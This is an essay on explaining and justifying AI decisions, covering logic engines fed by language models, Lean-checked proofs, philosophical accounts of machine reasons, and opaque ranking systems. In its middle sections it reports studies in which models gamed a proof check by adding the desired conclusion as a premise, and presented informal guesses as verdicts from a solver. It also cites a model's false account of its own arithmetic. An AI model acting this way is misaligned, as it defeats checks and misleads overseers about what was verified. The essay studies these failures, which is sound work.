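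The program had no information about Peter's parents. Its engine treats any statement it cannot prove as false, so it used the missing information as a step in the argument. Other engines treat gaps in the opposite way. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) describes a standard design in which a language model writes down a trial's minimum age, 18, and a patient's age, 52. A solver called Z3 then checks whether all the statements can be true together. They can, so the patient is eligible. If the record had not given an age, nothing would have contradicted the minimum, and the check would still have found the patient eligible. Both engines reason correctly, but a reader has to know how each one handles missing information.

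### From a letter to a refusal

Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, describe a small loan program that runs on rules and facts supplied by people. Suppose a bank adds a language model to read applicants' letters. Alex writes that he earns $5,000 a month, and that he and his sister pay $2,000 a month on a loan, half each. The language model extracts two facts:

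- Alex's monthly income is 5,000.
- Alex's monthly debt is 2,000.

The engine has two rules that matter here:

- Rule 1: a person's debt ratio is monthly debt divided by monthly income.
- Rule 2: if a person's debt ratio is above 0.35, the person is not eligible.

It prints this derivation:

2,000 / 5,000 = 0.40 (Rule 1)
0.40 is above 0.35
Alex is not eligible (Rule 2)

Each line follows from the facts and rules, and the engine took exactly these steps. But Alex pays only $1,000 of the debt, so his ratio is 0.20 and Rule 2 should not apply. The mistake was in the starting facts, before the derivation began. MYCIN's starting facts could at least be traced to what the user had told it, but here they differ from what Alex said.

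The rules can be wrong too. The limit in Seneviratne and colleagues' program is 0.349999, so an applicant with a ratio of exactly 0.35 fails. If the bank's policy allows ratios up to and including 35%, the program will wrongly refuse that applicant, even though each step of the derivation follows correctly from its rules.

The design still has a large advantage over a chain of thought, which a language model can bypass by taking its answer straight from the prompt. The logic engine never receives the letter, so anything in the letter that affects the decision, including something that should not, can do so only by changing a written fact or rule. Alex could find the wrong figure in a few seconds.

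### How often the translation is right

Tax law is a good test because it consists of rules that people have already written down. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses nine sections of the American tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguities. The task was to calculate how much tax somebody owes in each of 100 invented cases. The language model wrote a program in the logic language Prolog, and a Prolog engine ran it. If the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

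| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translated the statutes and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translated only the case, with statutes coded by people | 86 | 9 | 5 |

For the last row, GPT-5 also saw five similar cases that people had translated. Jurayj and colleagues point out that an auditor can inspect the program and be certain that it produced the answer, but this was also true of the nine wrong answers. The researchers could remove more errors by accepting an answer only if two methods agreed. When GPT-4.1 both worked out the tax itself and translated the case, the two answers matched in 47 cases, all of them right, and the other 53 cases went unanswered.

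A model may also do well on such questions because it saw them in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) therefore changed the figures in the statutes and the cases. On yes-or-no questions that involve numbers, GPT-5's accuracy when answering directly fell from 98% to 73%, but it stayed at 95% when the model translated the case for Prolog to solve. On questions without numbers, answering directly was more accurate (90% compared with 81%). Prolog helps most when there is a lot to calculate, but translation adds chances for error and saves little when the reasoning is simple.

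The statutes in both studies were tidy. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. The task was to decide whether a clause implied a statement, contradicted it, or did neither. A statement *H* follows from a clause *P* if *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true, which Z3 can check once both are written as formulas. Z3's verdicts were right 74.5% of the time with formulas written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 42.1% of the time with formulas written by a small Llama model. Translation was the main weakness. Models added obligations and permissions that were not in the contract, or wrote code that would not run.

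Wang and colleagues also asked each model to work from the formulas and report the verdict itself. This raised accuracy for all five models, to 83.0% for Claude. But in 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, the model reported that the statement followed or was contradicted when Z3 had found neither. The model had evidently reasoned informally and presented the result as if it came from the logic. Anyone shown the formulas next to the verdict would naturally assume that the verdict came from them. A derivation therefore counts as a trace only if the engine's output decides the answer.

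In legal cases, the "facts" are often judgements. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies the design to the Dutch law on undoing transactions that a debtor made before going bankrupt. One question is whether the debtor knew that creditors would suffer. In one of the ten test cases, all three language models found this knowledge unproven, and the coded law, though applied correctly to that finding, produced the wrong verdict.

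### Checking the translation

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) separates translations that will not run, which are easy to notice, from those that run but have the wrong meaning. *CPUNeSy* (2026) tries to catch the second kind by having a language model extract the facts of a contract dispute twice and giving no answer if the two versions differ. This removes random errors, but not a misreading that the model makes every time. In the Dutch case, even three different models made the same mistake.

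Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, check translations against a grammar of English that linguists built by hand. Many sentences have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" can mean either of these:

∀*x* (student(*x*) → ∃*y* (book(*y*) ∧ read(*x*, *y*)))

∃*y* (book(*y*) ∧ ∀*x* (student(*x*) → read(*x*, *y*)))

In the first reading, each student may have read a different book, while in the second they all read the same one. The program derives the readings that the grammar allows, and Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. On three sets of logic puzzles, every answer based on approved translations was right. But the system can't answer a puzzle if the translation of even one sentence is unapproved, so it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions in the three sets.

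The method covers only a limited range of English, and the grammar allows some readings that people would not intend. For example, the grammar let the program approve a translation of sentences like "Some student does not pass" that means no student passes. A bank that relied on that certificate would have a formal guarantee for the wrong reading.

### Proofs that Lean has checked

This approach has succeeded most clearly in mathematics. Mathematicians and AI systems can write theorems and proofs in a language called Lean, and a small core program called the kernel checks them. Lean treats each statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type.

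Suppose *r* is a proof that it rained, and *h* is a proof that if it rained, the streets are wet. In Lean, *h* is a function that turns any proof of rain into a proof of wet streets, so applying it to *r* gives *h r*, a proof that the streets are wet. The kernel checks that *r* has the type *h* accepts and that the result matches the theorem. It doesn't need the further premise the Tortoise demands, that *h* and *r* together imply the conclusion. A long proof contains a huge number of such steps, and the kernel rejects the proof if any of them doesn't fit, no matter who or what wrote it.

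In the autumn of 2026, AI systems used this method on some famous open problems. One concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, they are:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*
permanent = *ad* + *bc*

Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent is different, and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. This is the best-known form of VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November, Anthropic published a proof by an internal version of Claude. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), the model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version of about 73,000 lines. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours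 later.

The month before, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day.

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these two stages the context of discovery, which concerns how a thinker arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which concerns the grounds for accepting it. He illustrated the distinction with the difference between how someone finds a theorem and how he presents it to the public. A mathematician may get an idea from a dream, a bad analogy or a lucky mistake, but this doesn't count against the theorem if the proof is sound.

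A proof written by a language model can also be checked without knowing how the model found it. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, while 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The missing records would help researchers study how the model works, but the Lean proofs are no weaker without them. Even if the model's chain of thought had left out a hint or consisted of meaningless dots, a complete Lean proof would still justify the theorem.

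A Lean proof completely justifies the theorem but, unlike MYCIN's printout, explains almost nothing about how the system reached its conclusion.

### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) makes this point about VP ≠ VNP and mentions a case where it matters. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so adding a number is the same as subtracting it. The permanent then equals the determinant and is just as easy to compute, so mathematicians need a different polynomial to separate VP from VNP. Anthropic's theorem covers these systems too, so a formal version that mentioned only the permanent would have been false for them.

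A mathematician can check this by reading the theorem and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than reading 73,000 lines. Mathematicians also largely agree on what the definitions should be, and Lean's library already contains many of them. Everyday problems have no such library. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write both the premises and the proofs in Lean for 303 logic puzzles stated in English. A model that writes both could get any proof accepted by changing the premises.

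When the models wrote everything in one step, they seldom did this and usually reported failure instead. Kim and colleagues then fixed the premises first and asked for the proof separately. GPT-5 added new premises in 107 of 909 runs, often after a first attempt at the proof had failed. In more than half the cases they examined, the new premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two versions of the premises immediately reveals such additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added anything, but its wrong answers came from mistranslating the premises at the start, which the comparison does not reveal. In one run it translated a design *by* Max as a design that Max adores.

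### Proof without understanding

A correct proof of the right theorem may still give people little insight. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning every copy of a quantum game, when many are played at once, shrinks at a certain rate as the number of copies grows. He suspected that it shrinks much faster. An internal OpenAI model has now solved this problem, along with nine others that Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, describes as significant. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. He found the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque".

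Yuen is justified in believing the theorem before he understands why it is true. He is a little like Clancey's doctor with the tetracycline rule, although she had only her profession's word for the rule and he has a checked proof. Both would need to know more to see what would change under slightly different conditions. The same problem led the organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, to require a video in which an author explains each submitted paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, they say that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

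### Premises that people dispute

A proof justifies its conclusion only to someone who accepts the premises, as mathematicians mostly do. In Alex's case, the engine can prove that a ratio of 0.40 is above the limit of 0.35, but it can't prove that the limit is fair or that debt and income are the right things to compare. Doran and colleagues say that learned rules show how a system decides but not why, and the same is true of the rules in this derivation.

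Statutes help because they settle which rules an official must apply, even if people disagree about whether the rules are good. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) has a language model turn legislation into code and cite the clause behind each rule, so a reader can trace a decision to a rule and that rule to the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Judson et al., 2025) proposes checking public agencies' explanations of benefit decisions, as given in their letters, against the authorising statutes. Such a check could show that the reason stated in a letter is not a lawful ground for refusal, whatever the official's actual reason was.

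But people also disagree about what a text implies. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from the confidentiality agreements by strict logic, they found that 71 statements the original annotators had marked as implied needed an unstated assumption. For example, a clause that lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed" limits use to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Even under the strict definition, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

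Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would change the verdict, then having a lawyer decide whether to accept them. For this clause, the lawyer would have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose. No derivation can answer that, but she would know exactly which assumption she was being asked to accept.

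## Can a learned model have reasons of its own to give?

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues showed that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. We can therefore say that it labelled a particular husky a wolf because of the snow. That sentence resembles both "he left the party because of the last train", which gives the man's reason for leaving, and "the bridge fell because of the rust", which gives only a cause, since bridges have no reasons.

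The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a motivating reason as one that guides an agent and that she takes to favour and justify what she does. The snow guided the classifier, but it is much less clear whether a classifier can take snow to favour the answer "wolf". MYCIN's users could avoid this question because the specialists who supplied its rules had reasons for them. Nobody supplied the rule about snow, so if anything took snow to favour "wolf", it was the model.

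### Explaining a model by its beliefs and aims

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that we can explain models much as we explain people, by their beliefs and goals. He starts from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can suppose that it knows the rules and wants to win, and so expect it to make one of the best few moves. Calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits or studying its program would take far too long.

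Zerilli applies it to a neural network that predicts which prisoners would reoffend if paroled. The network has 80 inputs, such as age and past offences. Its "beliefs" are the facts that someone enters about a prisoner and the generalisations it acquired in training. One of these generalisations might be that a prisoner is high-risk if he is over 21 and his offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. If that were the only one, anyone could predict that the network would class an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low-risk. The network's "desire" is to assign risk scores, which Zerilli admits is trivial compared with its beliefs.

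Zerilli thinks a generalisation such as "snow indicates a wolf" plays the same part in predicting a network as a belief plays in predicting a person, and that we need assume nothing more. He does not claim that networks literally have beliefs, but he does not regard the word as a mere metaphor either. In many cases, he argues, an explanation is good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and reliably predicts what the model will do with other inputs. We can judge a town council's ban on tall buildings without scanning the members' brains if we know that they wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban would do so. Zerilli sees no general case for holding a machine in the same job to a stricter standard. If we learn that a classifier "believed" snow indicates a wolf, we know enough to dismiss its answer as unjustified.

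The example works well because the snow did cause the answers. But Zerilli also sees value in explanations that only predict a model's answers. Cynthia Rudin had objected that a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions of a model that uses criminal history. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading "in some measure" but valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. A prisoner preparing an appeal might judge it more harshly, because it would lead him to argue that the model used his race when he could have been checking his criminal record for errors.

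Zerilli grants that explanations with no mention of beliefs or aims would do just as well if they were equally brief and predictive. The concession is sensible, but it means his argument does not depend on the model having reasons. The argument shows at most that it is useful to talk as if the model had them.

### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the needs of the person who has to act on a model's advice. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, uses a program that recommends which job applicants to reject. He follows its recommendation to reject April, not knowing that the program made it because she is a Black woman. The program was accredited, so he had good grounds to trust it.

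On their account, people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Suppose someone switches on a light and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for switching on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so there may be nobody April can rightly blame. If an explanation listed her race, or even just her college, hobbies and postcode, Herbert would have reason to suspect discrimination, and he would be responsible if he went ahead anyway.

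In a second version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among the best three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The program ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the program or not. Baum and colleagues argue that comparing his past record with the program's may not settle the matter, because the two may be equally good and it is hard to establish whether a past appointment was the best available.

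An explanation that gives reasons would help Herbert find the source of the disagreement. He and the program may have different information about April's experience, which he can check, or they may give the same information a different role. Baum and colleagues imagine that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. In the program's assessment, the bribe cancels the credit for Yale and also counts against April's integrity. Herbert agrees that it cancels the credit, but he is a man of low morals and counts the bribe in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. If he learned only that the program would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had merely cancelled the credit for Yale or had also counted against her.

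Researchers could identify these roles from the program's behaviour. Suppose it gives the following scores to four applicants who are otherwise identical:

| Went to Yale | Mother offered a bribe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 13 |
| No | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | 8 |

Yale adds three points when there is no bribe and nothing when there is one, so the bribe cancels the credit for Yale. A bribe also takes two points from the applicant whose mother offered one in vain, so it counts against applicants in its own right.

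For Baum and colleagues, a motivating reason in a machine is little more than information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and the machine need not be aware of it. They also accept that the explanation may have to come from a simpler model that approximates the program's behaviour. This makes reason explanations feasible, but the standard is so weak that a thermostat also has a reason to turn on the heating.

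### Graff's objections

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to both Zerilli and Baum's group. He divides theories of motivating reasons into two families and argues that neither allows us to attribute reasons to black-box models.

According to one family of views, a person's reasons are states that cause her action or dispose her to it, but she must also regard something as counting in favour of what she does. Graff finds it unclear how anything in a black-box model could provide that attitude. The table of scores shows that a bribe lowers April's score, and a complete map of the network would show how, but neither would show that the program regarded the bribe as counting against her. Some philosophers reject Boghossian's demand that a reasoner take her premises to support her conclusion. They can say that it is enough for the program to *treat*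 the bribe as a point against April, but they would still have to explain how that differs from merely being affected by the bribe.

According to the other family, giving someone's reasons means interpreting her by showing what made the decision look good from her point of view. Anyone who offers such an explanation should be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision looked good. Suppose Herbert had turned April down because she would soon leave. If April asked why that mattered, he could say that the job takes a year to learn. If she asked why he cared about that, he could add that his last two managers left early and his staff are exhausted. These answers make sense to her because she recognises the concerns behind them. With the ranking program, such questions soon have no answer. Its training data linked profiles like April's with early departures, but the program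 was not worried about exhausted staff as Herbert was.

Graff concludes that we should treat these explanations as causal or something similar. He warns that calling them reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on the models too much. For example, Herbert might assume that a program with such sensible reasons for its view of April would also be sensible about an applicant with a very unusual career, as he could expect a colleague to be.

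The view that a learned model can have reasons of its own still has defenders. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain what AI systems do by the systems' own practical reasons. They start from the fact that people rely on these systems for their good performance. In a summary of this work in Utrecht University's workshop programme *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), Schmidt calls such explanations "not mere convenient fictions, but genuine descriptions of what drives system outputs".

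If a program works well, that is good evidence that its outputs depend on relevant facts, but this dependence may not be enough for the program to have reasons of its own. Smoke sets off a working smoke alarm and is an excellent reason for people to leave the building, yet few of us would call it the alarm's reason for ringing.

Herbert can get what he needs without settling this question. He needs to know which facts changed April's score, in which direction and by how much, and a sufficiently detailed causal explanation would give him that. He can then decide for himself whether those facts are good reasons. Graff's doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, develops a formal model that might suit this purpose. It represents reasons as the premises of rules that allow exceptions, and assigns numerical values to both the premises and the rules so that a program can add up the considerations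 on each side. Graff sketches how a program could learn these values by the method used to train neural networks. Such a program could list each consideration and its weight, much as MYCIN listed conditions and certainty factors, but on Graff's view it would still have no reasons of its own.

### Does the argument reach language models?

The explanations Graff criticises are mostly of classifications, such as "wolf" or "high risk". A language model can also answer further questions. If Herbert asked why it matters that April might leave, the model could write about the cost of recruiting and the strain on her team, and continue for as long as he liked. These are recognisable concerns, so it is harder to object that the model has no concerns.

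However, Graff also requires the answers to be accurate. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was just as recognisable, but it was false. A language model can usually produce an equally fluent case for hiring April if asked. The concerns it writes about are therefore weak evidence of what led to its recommendation.

Studying the model's internal states might provide better evidence. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs and goals whose content can be stated in a sentence. The experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento" was a small step in this direction, because it identified an internal state that represented Texas and helped produce the answer.

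Suppose researchers found two states in the model that advises Herbert, one representing the prediction that April will leave within a year and the other representing the aim of filling the post for a long time. Suppose also that the prediction lowered April's ranking only when the aim was present. If Herbert then wrote that the job would last only six months, the prediction should stop counting against her. This would be much closer to a motivating reason than the effect of snow on the wolf classifier, where no aim makes the snow matter. The Dallas experiment showed much less than this, but Graff's first objection does not rule out such a finding.

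Graff could still ask whether the aim is more than another cause. In his thesis, he argues that present AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", a phrase from Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains the idea in terms of community, with people able to make moral choices because they learn from each other and hold each other responsible. At the Utrecht University workshop, Jan Broersen similarly argued that language models generate behaviour without deliberative agency.

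Graff's objections seem right for the wolf classifier and Herbert's ranking program. For language models, experiments could show whether something like an aim makes a consideration count, but not whether having a reason also requires belonging to a community, because that is a disagreement about what a reason is.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

Evidence that people are poor at explaining themselves supports Zerilli's appeal to equal standards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, though it was a cause of their choices, and nearly everyone denied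 that it could have had an effect. Any difference in quality that they cited as a reason was imaginary.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses later experiments on choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then gave them the other photograph by sleight of hand and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Several philosophers have inferred from such results that human decisions are as opaque as a neural network's. They argue that if we accept plausible after-the-fact reasons from people, we should accept them from machines.

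Peters replies that this comparison leaves out what people do after giving a reason. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone equally inexperienced. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. To avoid such criticism, people try to act in line with the reasons they have given, so a stated reason can become a cause of later decisions even if it played no part in the first one.

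The choice-blindness experiments provide some support. When the deceived participants later saw the same two faces, they kept choosing the one they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many did not notice and defended the side they had not taken, and the change in their attitudes persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

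Peters contrasts this with an explanation program that attributes a prediction of reoffending to the prisoner's age when the network used ethnicity. The explanation has no effect on the network, so the program's explanation for the next prisoner will be just as wrong unless a programmer intervenes. An official who said she had based her decision on age would be under pressure to do so in future.

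This is an important difference, but it benefits future applicants more than the one already refused. If Herbert rejected April because of her race but cited her lack of experience, applying the experience rule faithfully from then on would not make his explanation true. It might even make the original decision look respectable. Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons, because they are rarely accused of inconsistency. Such accusations may be rare because few people see enough decisions to make them. April, for example, never sees the other applicants' files. Peters knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

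### When a language model answers "why?"

The easiest way to ask a language model for its reasons is to type "why?", but there is a simple argument that the reply is not an explanation. The model produces the reply by running again with the conversation as its input and generating text that suits the question. MYCIN answered HOW by looking up its earlier steps in the history tree. A language model can draw on its internal activity from earlier in the conversation, but nothing in its design ensures that its reply reports that activity. The reply may therefore be no more connected to the original decision than a guess by someone else.

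Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that learned models are best thought of as mathematical objects, so explanations of why certain inputs give a certain output need not be causal. One example of a non-causal explanation is the abductive explanation of a loan decision, which proves that a clean record and a steady job guarantee approval.

Unlike the loan applicant, Herbert has no proof, only the model's written explanation. If a language model writes that it ranked April low because people with her profile soon leave, this implies she would rank higher if she were likely to stay. Herbert can test this by changing April's file and asking for a new ranking in a separate conversation. Until someone does, the explanation is a hypothesis about the model, and the fact that the model wrote it is weak evidence that it is true.

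The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of giving reasons, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), suggests a different test, based on how a speaker handles a claim after making it. On his account, anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. She has to accept what follows from it, show that she is entitled to it if challenged, and repair or withdraw it if it conflicts with something else she accepts. A parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things makes no claim, because it cannot conclude that the thing is coloured or deny that it is green. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, consider this approach well suited to language models because it starts from the norms of language, so nobody has to decide first whether the models have minds or intentions.

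In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies Brandom's standard to a short answer that Claude Sonnet gave about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treats the answer as a set of commitments and challenges them, for example by forcing a shift to more morally loaded words. One answer from one model can't support conclusions about language models in general, but anyone can use the same method on other answers.

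Herbert could use it too. Suppose the model writes that people with April's profile usually leave within a year, and he replies that the last three stayed for five years. To meet Brandom's standard, the model would have to defend, restrict or withdraw its claim, and if it withdrew the claim, reconsider the ranking too. A model that gave way to every objection would fail, because Herbert could then make it withdraw a true claim as easily as a false one. But a language model can at least attempt to meet the standard. Its earlier statements remain in its input and can influence what it writes next, whereas the explanation programs Peters described had no effect on the networks they explained.

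The commitment also has to outlast the conversation. When another applicant with April's profile applies, the model may start afresh, with the same parameters but no record of what it wrote to Herbert. It could then recommend that applicant without any sign that this conflicts with the reason it gave him. The company could prevent this by storing the reason and including it with each new application, or by checking later rankings against it. But then the company would be keeping the commitment, and Herbert would have to answer April if she complained that someone with her profile had got the job.

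## Can a decision be justified without knowing how it was reached?

Suppose Herbert never finds out how the program ranked April. He could still read her file and tell her that the other applicants have done more of this kind of work. If that is true and experience matters for the job, he has given her a good reason for the rejection, whether or not the program used it. A Lean proof justifies a theorem in much the same way, however a model found the proof.

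Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by an automated decision are owed normative reasons for it, meaning the considerations that really count in its favour, but not an account of how the system reached it. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

### Tom's place in the queue

In Babic and colleagues' main example, a hospital uses an opaque system to rank patients for scarce donor kidneys. Tom is low in the queue and demands to know why. The usual technical answer would come from a program such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to the system's behaviour around a single case. The formula is accurate only near that case, so Tom's would differ from the next patient's. Babic and colleagues argue that it doesn't give Tom the motivating reason he expects, because the system didn't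 use it to rank him. They argue that it doesn't give him a good normative reason either, because fitting a formula to a system doesn't show what is right.

They would instead have people compare Tom with the other patients on how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would give. People may also insist that race and religion must never count, whatever the consequences. If Tom's position fits these considerations, someone can tell him why it is acceptable without reproducing the model's internal workings.

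A system can fail this test. In one hypothetical queue, the system puts 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify that order. One possible defence is that it was decided by coin tosses, since a lottery treats everybody alike. They think a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but is ordinarily the wrong way to allocate kidneys.

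Someone can defend the list as the result of a lottery only if they know that a lottery was held, because a racist rule could have produced exactly the same list. Babic and colleagues allow that a justification may rest on the process, the outcome or both, but if the model is opaque, the hospital may be able to examine only the outcome.

They compare their proposal to an appeal court. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually takes the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons in his written opinion. She does not investigate his motives, even though he may be a former prosecutor who leans towards the police. This seems sensible, because people are bad at reporting their own motives.

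A trial judge writes the opinion on his own decision, but the staff in Tom's hospital would be writing one for a decision they did not make, which weakens the comparison.

Babic and colleagues also admit in a footnote that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant on appeal. They call such cases extreme, but the exception is hard to limit to them. A bribed judge can write a flawless opinion, so if only the quality of the stated reasons mattered, the bribe would be irrelevant on appeal. The bribe matters because the parties are entitled to a judge who decides on the merits, as well as to a decision that the merits support.

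### When a good reason hides a bad one

Suppose the hospital's system gives a patient one point for each year spent waiting and one for each year of life the transplant should add. In training, it also learned to take two points off anyone from Tom's district, where most of the city's Black patients live. Nobody at the hospital knows about the deduction. One month the system compares Tom with Carl, and the next month it compares Dana, who lives in Tom's district, with Erik.

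| Patient | Years waited | Years gained | Proper total | System's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 4 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Carl | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Dana | 7 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Erik | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Carl goes ahead of Tom, and the staff tell Tom that Carl has waited two years longer. Erik goes ahead of Dana, and they tell Dana that Erik stands to gain two more years of life. Both statements are true and are good reasons, but Tom and Dana would each have gone first without the deduction.

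Someone reviewing either explanation alone would find no fault with it, because reasonable people could defend either order. Babic and colleagues say that justifications are typically not unique. The more outcomes good reasons would support, the more often an improper factor can decide among them. A reviewer would have to compare both cases to see that the staff relied on waiting time when it favoured Carl and ignored it when it favoured Dana.

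The hospital could close most of this gap by deciding beforehand how much each consideration counts. If a year of waiting and a year of life are worth one point each, Tom's score of 13 is higher than Carl's 12, and anyone can see that the model's ranking is wrong without looking inside the model. This works for a queue with an agreed formula, but Herbert has no agreed formula for weighing a foreign language against a year of experience.

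Babic and colleagues give another example that comes close to this problem. During a flu outbreak, doctors treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the doctors' measure often misses illness in Black patients. To tell which is true, the doctors need to know how the refusals came about. They could find out by re-examining the refused patients with a better test, without examining a model's inner workings, but not by writing a good reason for each refusal.

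Babic and colleagues also describe a fully transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system is not enough for trusting it. But people would stop trusting this system *because* they understood it, and would have gone on trusting it if it had been opaque.

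*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system can violate these duties. On this view, the hospital may have wronged Tom even though another hospital could properly have put Carl first, just as a bribed judge wrongs the losing party even if an honest judge could have ruled the same way.

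### Right most of the time

A different defence of opaque systems relies on their record. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) discusses and replies to three versions of it. In 2021 the philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued for computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because it comes from a reliable system. To be reliable in their sense, a system must score well on tests, and its design, use and maintenance must meet standards that include expert knowledge. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well, because experts do not regard the shape of a face as a sign of criminality.

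Alex London made this case in 2019 by pointing out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Paracetamol, an example from Babic and colleagues, has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how. London worries that a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will miss diseases that the more accurate one would have caught. A year later, Maya Krishnan added that preventing discrimination does not require explanations either, because researchers can compare a model's outcomes for different groups and correct a bias without being able to interpret the model.

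This argument works well for a doctor choosing between two systems, but much less well for the person a system decides about. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 950 of them correctly, and tells every applicant that its refusals are right 95% of the time. That gives the 50 people it wrongly refused some reason to think their refusals were correct, but no figure they could show is out of date and no rule they could challenge as unfair. Unlike a checked proof, which supports the particular theorem it proves, the bank's record supports only its refusals as a group.

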